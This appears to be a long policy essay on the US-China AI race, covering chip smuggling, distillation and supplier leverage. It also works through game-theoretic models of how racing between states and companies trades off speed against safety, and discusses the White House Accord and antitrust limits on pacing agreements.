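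Whether distillation is theft is a separate question from how much it helps. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the accusations do not measure how large a role it plays in Chinese AI as a whole. If that role is large, American companies could lengthen their lead by keeping their best models private or selling them only to selected customers.

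### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) bases its middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents on two methods. The first adds up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which total nearly 300,000, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling to reach about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each is thought to sell, which gives about 700,000. The agreement is reassuring, though both methods rely on some of the same cases. Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that goes undetected, which Epoch AI puts between 20% and 90%.

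Trade statistics provide separate evidence about chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Smuggling has mattered a good deal to China, but the estimated total of smuggled chips is well under half of what OpenAI uses. Renting is harder to measure. Chinese companies could generally rent chips in foreign data centres legally, at least until the American restrictions of November 2026, and Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes these chips.

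### Why there is no third country

Many governments and large companies outside China could afford the $216 million a year that Z.ai spends on research compute. American allies can also buy Nvidia chips, which Chinese companies often cannot. If followers needed only money and chips, there should be several more of them.

The market probably explains much of the difference. Chinese developers do not have to compete with ChatGPT or Claude at home. European, Japanese and Korean developers have to compete with these better American models and also with Chinese open-weight models that are free to download. Gordon reports that Alibaba's Qwen has become an important choice for start-ups that do not want to pay for American models, with users in South-East Asia, the Middle East and the West.

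The French company Mistral, which released Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, can buy chips from Nvidia and has hired researchers from companies such as OpenAI, so chips and talent do not rule it out of frontier development. But one gigawatt of computing capacity, about half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, would cost it $38 billion, and it would then need enough customers to pay for the next, larger expansion. Mistral could instead follow the frontier at lower cost, as Z.ai does, but unlike Z.ai it would face American rivals in its home market.

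Other countries have some of what frontier development needs, but put it to use elsewhere. DeepMind, now one of the world's best-equipped developers, began in London, but Google bought it in 2014. The Gulf states have money and energy, but invest much of their money in other countries' AI companies. South Korea and Japan have strong electronics industries that profit from supplying the AI boom. Both were among the ten largest exporters of AI-related goods, according to Allianz Trade research in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. For these countries, selling to both leaders may be safer than competing with them.

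### The leverage of suppliers

Neither leading country can make the best AI chips alone. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a briefing from WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese firms, reports that Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips and that about 3% are made in the United States. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung are major suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components.

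A chip needs all of these things, so any one of the suppliers could in theory hold up production, though some would take longer than others. Existing EUV machines would keep printing chips for years after ASML stopped selling new ones. A halt in memory shipments would slow production sooner, although China's stockpile shows that a buyer with enough warning can manage for more than a year.

Each supplier would lose its largest customers if it used this power, and Taiwan and South Korea also depend on the United States for their defence. So far this leverage has mainly benefited the United States, by keeping EUV machines and advanced memory from China. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as America's.

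These difficulties are the main argument for a coalition of middle powers, meaning countries with economic weight but no frontier developer. A coalition could help its members withstand retaliation, which would make it more credible that they would attach conditions to their supplies, such as access to the best models or limits on dangerous development. It would add little power to stop production, because ASML or TSMC can already do that alone.

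Other proposals would have such countries pool their money to build their own frontier developer. Five countries could build a one-gigawatt data centre for less than $8 billion each. They would still have to agree on where to put it and who would control it, and find customers for the developer's models. If they succeeded, they would also add a third competitor to the race.

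## How does racing lower the level of safety?

An extra competitor can make a race more dangerous, because each developer can gain on its rivals by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a simple model of this incentive, and much of the later theory builds on it.

### A race that the highest score wins

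In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

Since the score subtracts safety from capability, both can be measured in time. Suppose full precautions take a year. A team whose capability is 0.5 higher than its rival's is six months ahead, and it loses that lead if it spends six months longer on safety than the rival. If µ is 1.5, the strongest possible team is 18 months ahead of the weakest. When µ is larger, capability counts for more and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

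A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity, the loss a team suffers when another team succeeds instead. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All the teams are therefore in the same position and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to reality in 2013, when developers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

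Now let one team cut its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. A win gives it s on average, while a rival's win gives it (1 − e)s, so each extra win is worth the difference, es. The team therefore gains ε × es/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε, which costs it ε/n. The team has no reason to move in either direction when the gain equals the cost:

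es/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

If two teams with µ = 1.5 and e = 1 both start at complete safety, a team that cuts its safety by 0.03 raises its chance of winning by 0.02. A win is worth 1, so the team gains about 0.02, and it loses only half of 0.03, or 0.015, from the added risk of disaster. Each team therefore has a reason to cut. As both keep cutting, a win becomes worth less, because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. At s = 0.75, the extra 0.02 chance of winning is worth only 0.015, which equals the loss from the added risk, so the teams stop cutting.

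The chance of disaster is now 25%, yet each team still wins half the time, as it did when both were completely safe. With five teams, the same formula gives s = 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster, because a team that wins only a fifth of the time has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

### What the teams know about one another

If each team knows its own capability but not the others', a team with capability c chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Weaker teams take more risk because they seldom win and so seldom suffer the consequences. With two teams and e = 1, each sets its safety at half its capability. When µ is 1.5, the winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

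If all capabilities are public, the result depends on Δ, the leader's margin over the second team. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to slightly below s − Δ. It then gets about s − Δ on average, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is better whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. For example, if e = 1 and full precautions take a year, a leader that is six months ahead chooses s = 0.5. If the two teams are level, neither takes any precautions and disaster is certain. Neither can prevent it by holding back, since the other would then win with no precautions.

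The table shows the chance of disaster that the model's formulas give.

| Teams | µ | e | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. But in the last row, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own, so Armstrong and colleagues' summary that more information means more danger does not hold at every step. This is because lower enmity increases safety more when capabilities are public. Halving e from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety under public information, from Δ to 2Δ, but raises a team's safety by only a third under private information, from c/2 to c/1.5.

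Adding teams usually increases the danger, but under private information it can reduce the danger if capability matters enough. Only weak teams take risks under private information, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are many teams. With e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the chance of disaster is 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

The United States and China are closest to the public case, since each can test the other's released models, although neither can see what the other has not released. If full precautions took a year, a lead of four to eight months would allow the leader a safety level between one third and two thirds at e = 1. The year is an invented figure. If full precautions took three months, the same lead would leave time for all of them. In this model, how much safety a lead allows depends on how long full precautions take, which nobody knows for frontier AI.

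### What the result depends on

The modeled race has one winner, and only the winner's precautions matter. A loser that took no precautions does no harm, because it never uses its AI. In reality, each country has several developers, and even those in second place release one model after another. The modeled teams also choose their precautions only once, so they cannot watch each other and respond, as two governments could over several years.

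The figures for µ = 1.5 also assume e = 1, which makes a disaster no worse than defeat. Many people would consider a disaster that kills millions far worse than coming second. If a disaster is ten times as bad as defeat (e = 0.1), the chances of disaster for two teams fall from 25% to 0%, from 50% to 18%, and from 52% to 7%. Two governments that feared losing control of AI much more than losing the race would race far more carefully.

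Nobody has measured µ or e for a real race, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

### When luck helps decide the winner

In Armstrong's model the highest score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck in a race between two states. A state whose score is higher by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)), where m is what they call the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning. A state that is ahead by 0.5 wins 62% of the time at m = 1 and 99% of the time at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

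More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state that cuts safety can be more confident that doing so will improve its chance of winning. When luck matters more, cutting safety makes a disaster more likely without improving the chance of winning much. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works, and high when a new technology improves on an existing one. By that test, the frontier AI race looks fairly decisive, since developers mostly improve on models they already have, though an unexpected new method can still appear.

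The model's main historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates were much better, and the United States could forecast how long a bomb would take. It then spent heavily to build one quickly. In 1945 it went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that an explosion could ignite the atmosphere and his colleagues were still worried. The timing fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war by 1942, which would have been reason enough to hurry.

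Luck also changes the effect of information. When capabilities become public, two states may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut their precautions sharply. In an example with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and riskier when m is above 6. Publicity adds little danger even in very decisive races of this kind, since Armstrong's formulas give 49% in both cases for these values.

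Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show what can happen when a state believes it is behind but cannot check. Soviet leaders exaggerated how many intercontinental missiles they had, hoping the United States would give way. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue an honest and credible Soviet count might have prevented the build-up. But the United States kept building after it learned the truth, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so its mistake cannot explain most of them. The example also concerns the number of missiles and offers little evidence about their safety.

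The paper then drops the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser also tests or uses dangerous systems, its carelessness can harm everyone. Each team's own precautions then give it less protection, so it takes fewer of them. In the example of two teams with no information, µ = 1.5 and e = 1, counting both teams' precautions equally lowers safety from 0.75 to 0.375 and raises the chance of disaster from 25% to 62.5%. This version is closer to the case of the United States and China, since either country's models could cause a disaster.

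Differences in how much the two states fear a disaster also affect safety. The state that fears it more will still cut safety when it races against a less careful rival, and will cut it further than it would against an equally careful one. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect democracies to be the more careful side, by analogy with their greater efforts to avoid casualties in war, but this is an assumption of the model rather than a finding about AI.

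### When safer technology makes the race riskier

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask whether progress in safety research lowers the total risk of a race. In their model, two states each have one of three levels of knowledge about a technology, and a fixed chance of moving up a level at the end of each period. In each period, a state can wait or deploy any version of the technology it knows how to build.

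The most powerful AI system a state can build is also the one it understands least, so it carries the highest risk of disaster. A weaker system is safer but less likely to win the race. A state that reaches the third level can win without any risk. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by e, and a disaster lowers it by 1. Since e is less than 1, a disaster is always worse than losing.

The paper's main result is that making the most powerful version of the technology safer can raise the total risk. In one example, e is 0.3, one state is a level ahead, and a version one level below a state's knowledge has a 5% risk of disaster each time that state deploys it. If the risk of the most powerful version is above about 20%, neither state deploys anything until the laggard catches up or the leader reaches the safe level. If it is below about 17%, both states deploy their most powerful versions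 immediately.

Suppose researchers reduce the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 16%. At 22%, both states wait, and there is a 43% chance that the laggard catches up before the leader reaches the safe level. If it does, the two compete with weaker versions, which lead to disaster about 9% of the time. The total risk is therefore 43% of 9%, or about 4%. At 16%, both states stop waiting, and the total risk is about 17%. The race is now roughly four times as likely to end in disaster, even though the technology is safer.

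This is called risk compensation, which means that people take more risks when each one becomes less dangerous. It is a problem only where states were holding back from the most dangerous versions. If they already deploy the most powerful systems they can build, safety research lowers the total risk. Hostile rivals are more likely to be doing that, so safety research is more likely to help when rivals are hostile than when they are on better terms. The jump from 4% to 17% is sudden partly because the states have only a few versions to choose from. With more versions, they would probably take on extra risk more gradually.

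The draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and colleagues, also disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues about close races. In Armstrong and colleagues' public-information case, a race is most dangerous when the teams are level. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it can be safer when the laggard catches up. If enmity is high, so that the laggard hates to lose, and it has a good enough chance of winning, it will gamble on a technology it barely understands. Once it has caught up, it can deploy an equally powerful version more safely. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, it waits, and the race becomes more dangerous when it catches up. The model therefore gives no general answer on whether a close race is safer than an unequal one.

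Some experimental evidence supports the idea that whoever is behind in a race acts more recklessly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race game were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. Governments may behave differently from individuals in a game.

### The price of compute

All these models take a team's capability as given. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers instead buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The model measures safety by the odds that a developer causes no disaster, where odds of 9 to 1 mean a 90% chance.

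The result depends on how quickly compute improves performance and safety. Performance grows with the compute used for it, raised to the power β, and safety grows with the compute used for it, raised to the power α. But safety also becomes harder as systems become more powerful, at a rate θ. If a developer doubles the compute it uses for both performance and safety, its odds of avoiding disaster are multiplied by 2^(α − θβ).

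If α and β are both 0.5 and the odds of avoiding disaster start at 9 to 1, doubling all the compute raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 90% to about 91% when θ is 0.5, but lowers it to about 86% when θ is 2. So when two developers are identical, more expensive compute makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Nobody has good estimates of θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite one paper in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they grew, but this is weak evidence about the risk of a disaster.

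This result concerns a price of compute that both sides pay. Export controls raise the price for China alone, which is closer to the paper's analysis of subsidies for one developer. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because the rival can no longer compete and the subsidised developer can use its cheap compute for safety. This holds only if performance benefits the developer only by helping it win. If the developer wants the most powerful system as soon as possible for its own sake, it may keep rushing even when no rival can compete.

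When safety is hard to maintain as performance grows, a modest subsidy for one developer can make the race more dangerous than no subsidy would. If a government subsidises one anyway, it does less harm by choosing the developer that is better at turning compute into performance. Helping the weaker developer narrows the gap between the two, and both then take less care over safety.

In the model, a government subsidy to the more careful developer reliably raises safety only when two conditions hold: one developer believes that safety is far harder to achieve than its rival believes, and only the winner can cause a disaster. When the difference in beliefs is small, the subsidy often lowers safety, because the less careful developer cuts its precautions to keep up. Sometimes it is better to subsidise the developer that fears a disaster less, because that developer is more inclined to neglect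 safety under pressure. Jensen and colleagues could not prove these results mathematically. They checked them by computer for many combinations of values, so there may be exceptions among the combinations they did not try.

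## Does it matter that each country has several competing companies?

Companies decide how fast to build AI, and many of their closest rivals are in the same country, but most models of a race between the United States and China treat each country as a single player. The White House welcomes the rivalry among American companies. "We're blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs," the economic official Ryan Baasch said in March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Companies within each country could keep racing each other even if both governments wanted to slow down.

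### What a month's delay costs a company

The economist Li Gan models the domestic race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 preprint. The model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of N companies chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. A disaster at any company ruins them all. Without a disaster, every company has a business worth B, and one also wins a prize Π for leading the market. Finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning the prize.

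Delay lowers the risk in this model because it gives safety research more time. Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period and calculates how much one more month would take off the total. A reduction of 0.01, or 1%, raises the chance of avoiding disaster by about a hundredth, for example from 50% to 50.5%. A company speeds up until the reduction from a month's delay by all the companies would exceed its hurdle:

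Nr + κ(N−1)Π/(Π + NB)

Here r is the monthly rate at which a company discounts later income, and κ measures how much a head start helps. Gan sets r at 0.0025, κ at 0.075 and Π at 3B. With these values, a company a year ahead of a rival is about 2.5 times as likely to win the prize.

Suppose there are three companies, B is 1 and the prize is 3. When the companies are level, each expects 1 from its business and has a one-third chance of the prize, for an expected payoff of 2. A month's head start raises a company's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 35% and its expected payoff to 2.05, a gain of 2.5%. Earlier income adds another 0.25%, so a company that waits a month gives up 2.75% of its expected payoff. But if it waits alone, it removes only a third of the hazard that all three could remove by waiting together. A month's delay by all three must therefore reduce hazard by 3 × 2.75%, or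 about 8.3%, before it is worthwhile for one company to wait alone.

A rule that slowed every company equally would leave their chances of winning unchanged. Together they would lose only the 0.25% that comes from receiving income later, so their hurdle would be 0.25%.

| Number of companies | Hurdle per month, same total hazard | Length of takeoff period | Chance of disaster | Hurdle per month, same hazard per company |
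|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 27.7 months | 53% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 14.6 months | 81% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 14.6 months | 81% | 7.5% |
| 3, under a common rule | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% | 0.25% |

The race lengths and chances of disaster correspond to the first hurdle column. The race ends at the same time with four companies as with five because in both cases the companies already put 95% of their compute into research, the most the model allows.

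### How far to trust these numbers

Gan takes the assumptions of 18 months and a 75% risk from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chooses κ so that three companies race at that speed. The model therefore calculates how much a common rule would slow companies if they raced this fast, but it cannot show that they do.

The common rule is also close to a halt, because companies would spend only 0.06% of their compute on capability research, though their total compute would keep growing. The calculation leaves out what customers would lose by waiting for better models. If the rule could lengthen the takeoff period by no more than 12 months, the period would last 30 months and the risk would be 47%.

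Much depends on how fast safety research progresses. Gan assumes that a year of it cuts the hazard at every later stage by about 64%. If safety did not improve with time, slowing down would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and the companies would not slow down even under a common rule. The starting risk matters too. If racing carried a 25% risk of disaster instead of 75%, the hurdle for three companies would be 1.7%, still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule.

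The effect of extra companies also depends on how much hazard each one adds. In the main version, each company causes 1/N of the total hazard, so five companies create no more danger than two if they all work at the same speed. This separates the effect of competition from the danger of having more projects. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of hazard, the hurdle peaks at three companies and then falls, as the last column of the table shows. Five companies would then race less hard than three, but total risk still rises with each additional company up to five, the most Gan calculates.

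In the model, complete openness slows companies as much as the common rule does. If every company published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would take into account the full danger of its own research because that research would advance everyone. Real companies publish late and keep some work private. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, so an American government worried about China would have a reason not to require such openness.

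### Would fewer companies be safer?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. In Gan's model, every new company has its own compute. In this paper's model, the companies divide a fixed pool of resources, and each splits its share between speed and safety. Adding companies shifts resources towards speed, which brings AGI sooner and makes a disaster more likely when it arrives.

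When enough companies compete, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A disaster would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that companies may support industry-wide rules because the rules would relieve them of pressure to sacrifice safety. Executives can therefore warn about AI, build it quickly and ask for regulation without contradicting themselves.

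The number of companies also affects whether limiting their resources helps. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner. When there are few companies, more resources can also make AGI safer, because each company can do more safety work. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A government that sees having five frontier developers as an advantage would find this policy hard to adopt, and it would concentrate power over AI in fewer companies.

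The two models differ on what one careful company can achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a credible commitment to go slowly should lead rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, if one of three companies cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their compute. The risk then falls from 75% to 57%, whereas it would fall to 6% if all three followed the rule. When the prize is small compared with the value of staying in business, rivals may even speed up.

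Competition can also encourage safety when customers bear the cost of failures. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a developer sells access to its model to businesses, which pay more for a safer model because it saves them money. Competition among those businesses generally raises the developer's investment in safety. But the analysis leaves out catastrophic risks. Customers have little reason to pay for protection against harm that falls mostly on other people, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes. Competition may therefore make AI products more reliable without making companies careful enough about disasters.

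### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up controls that monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, and an internal team to check that the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator will also check them, and an independent committee of the board will oversee the process. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies do not have to use the same auditor or testing method. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

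The accord sets no speed limit and no penalties, so Gan expects it not to slow the race, since each company still gains as much as before by going faster. The accord could still lower the risk by increasing safety work. If every company raised safety's share of its compute from 5% to 25%, the risk in the model would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the companies would also spend more on capability research. However, nothing in the accord requires that increase. The model also cannot measure the accord's most direct benefit, that an outside evaluator may find a fault the company missed.

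Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of turning the four measures into law. They already have a little official weight, because the Justice Department cited the accord in a December memo on the controls it expects companies to have, though the department said it would not be a "general regulator" of AI (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). Even if Congress made all four measures compulsory, companies could still develop AI as fast as they liked.

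### Can a government bind its own companies?

American companies would take a legal risk if they agreed among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their purpose, and judge others by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. A plain agreement to develop AI more slowly could fall into the first group as a restriction on output, in which case a safety justification would probably not save it. Companies would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together but each set its own timetable.

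This risk is already real. In September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that their leaders made an illegal deal when they publicly supported Amodei's call for pacing. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said companies didn't need to wait for one, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

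Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use it to keep out new ones. Two former antitrust officials, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also see no need for an exemption, and Kanter says the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the official guidance on sharing information about cyber threats does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development. Companies can probably warn one another about a dangerous flaw, but it is much less clear whether they can agree to a six-month delay.

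Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle for the government than for companies. If Congress limited the pace of AI development, companies that obeyed would be following the law rather than conspiring. Even the subscribers who are suing say they do not object to companies asking for regulation. Export controls show that Washington can restrict what companies do even when the restrictions cost them sales. So far, though, it has chosen voluntary measures for AI safety. Its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems was still unpublished on 9 September, when a group of advocates asked Trump to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

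The Chinese government has more direct power over companies. In 2020, regulators stopped the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group days before trading was due to begin. Since 2023, developers have had to submit public chatbots for a security assessment before release. Beijing could probably order a slowdown by its leading developers more quickly than Congress could pass a law requiring one. But it has used these powers mainly for censorship, data security and control of finance, and it also wants China to lead in AI. Local governments have invested in rival developers, so they too have a stake in the domestic race.

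Either government may also want its companies to race, because competition at home helps the country keep up with its rival. If both governments controlled their companies completely, each country might behave like one company in Gan's model. The hurdle for two companies is 5.0%, compared with 12.5% for five, but it is still 20 times the hurdle under a common rule. This comparison is only illustrative, since governments want more than profit, but it suggests that much of the race between the countries would remain even if each government controlled its companies.

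### Are two powers more stable than many?

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several. Each of the two knows which rival to watch, and relies mainly on its own strength rather than on allies that might desert it. They are therefore less likely to make the miscalculations that can lead several great powers into war. His argument supports the view that the United States and China could manage their rivalry over AI more easily than a larger group of powers could.

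But Waltz was explaining how great powers avoid war, and they can do that while racing hard. He thought two powers were prone to overreact to each other's gains, but he considered overreaction less dangerous than miscalculation because it mostly led to unnecessary spending on weapons or to limited wars. With AI, overreaction could mean building dangerous systems sooner and testing them less, which is the risk a slower race would reduce. The American and Soviet governments also controlled their own nuclear weapons. If an American company overtakes its domestic rivals with a new model, the Chinese government may treat this as an American advance, even though the US government didn't order it, and push Chinese companies to respond.

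## Is racing in each country's own interest?

Advocates of racing say a country should try to build superintelligence first whatever its rival does. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the free world's survival would be at stake. When a public statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a plan to build it, backed by more than $53 billion. It argued that the United States would give China an enormous advantage by pausing alone.

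*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes and criticises the case for racing. Supporters of racing rank the outcomes for a country, from best to worst, as racing alone (worth 4, say), mutual restraint (3), a mutual race (2) and restraint while the rival races (0). This ranking makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. Critics think a country does better under mutual restraint than by racing alone, because a catastrophe would ruin the winner too. If they are right, it is a trust game instead.

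Some arguments for developing AI quickly apply even without a rival. AGI might cure diseases and make everyone richer, and every year of delay would postpone those benefits. Researchers may also need more capable systems to study how to make AI act as people intend, so a pause could slow safety work. Most models of the race leave out this possibility and are built on the assumption that slower development is safer.

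### Four possible outcomes

Roussel and colleagues calculate when each side is right. In their model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each can race or pause. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, which is a catastrophe for both. A state that pauses avoids this risk if it wins, but it is less likely to win.

The result depends on four quantities:

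- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in compute, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control, C, measures how bad a catastrophe is. A catastrophe is worth −C, and C can be much larger than 1.
- Uncertainty, σ, measures how much luck affects who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one side always wins.

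When C is low, both states race, which the paper calls Preemption. When C is high, both pause, which it calls Safe Harmony. In between, the states can face a trust game, in which it is an equilibrium for both to pause and also for both to race. If one state is ahead, the outcome can also be Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races.

The 15% figure is rough. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which 38% to 51% gave disasters of this size at least a 10% chance. But the surveys asked about AI in general and did not compare racing with pausing. The model also assumes that a pause removes the risk completely.

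### An example with equal rivals

The example below applies the paper's formulas to illustrative numbers that are not from the paper. The two countries are level and W is 1, so a safe defeat is worth 0. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins 75% of the time, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.14.

| Choices | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to A if C = 1 | If C = 3 | If C = 6 |
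|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A races, B pauses | 11.25% | 0.53 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| A pauses, B races | 11.25% | 0.14 | −0.09 | −0.43 |
| Both race | 15% | 0.28 | −0.03 | −0.48 |

For example, if A races alone, it wins 75% of the time, and 85% of those wins are safe. That is worth about 0.64. At C = 3, the 11.25% chance of catastrophe subtracts about 0.34, leaving 0.30.

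At C = 1, A does better by racing whatever B does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At C = 3, A does better by racing if B races and pausing if B pauses. At C = 6, A does better by pausing whatever B does. Racing is the only equilibrium when C is below about 1.2, and pausing is the only equilibrium when C is above about 4.7. Between those values, both are equilibria.

C must be much higher for a country to pause when its rival is racing, because the rival is already creating much of the danger. If A joins a race that B has started, A's chance of winning rises from 25% to 50%, while the chance of catastrophe rises only from 11.25% to 15%.

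In the trust game, a country needs less trust to justify pausing as C rises. At C = 2, A should pause only if it thinks B is at least 53% likely to pause. That threshold falls to 24% at C = 3 and 7% at C = 4.

To see what these values of C mean, suppose a government must choose between a safe defeat and a gamble that ends in either victory or catastrophe. At C = 1.2, it would gamble if the chance of catastrophe were below about 45%, and at C = 4.7, only if it were below about 18%. So in this example, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma only if their governments would risk about a 45% chance of catastrophe to avoid losing.

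Countries have more reason to race when luck matters less, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. If σ is 0.1, a lone racer wins 82% of the time, and the two thresholds rise to 1.6 and 8.9. If σ is 0.2, a lone racer wins 68% of the time, and the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2.

### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Now suppose one country is ahead and wins 80% of the time when both make the same choice. If the leader pauses, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 20% to 43% by racing, which is worth the risk at C = 2. Even if the laggard races, the leader does better to pause, because it keeps a 57% chance of winning safely, and racing would put that safety at risk.

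The leader pauses while its rival races when C, the harm from a catastrophe, is between about 1.3 and 2.6. Below that range both countries race, and above it both pause. Evenly matched rivals are certain to pause only when C is above 4.7, so a clear lead can make a mutual pause easier to reach. But if C is moderate, an American lead of some months would tempt China to race while the United States paused.

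The model gives each state one decision, with only two options. Roussel and colleagues expect that a middle course, in which a state keeps developing AI but spends more on safety, would sometimes be best. Two states that could watch each other and respond would have further reasons for restraint.

### Would the winner really take everything?

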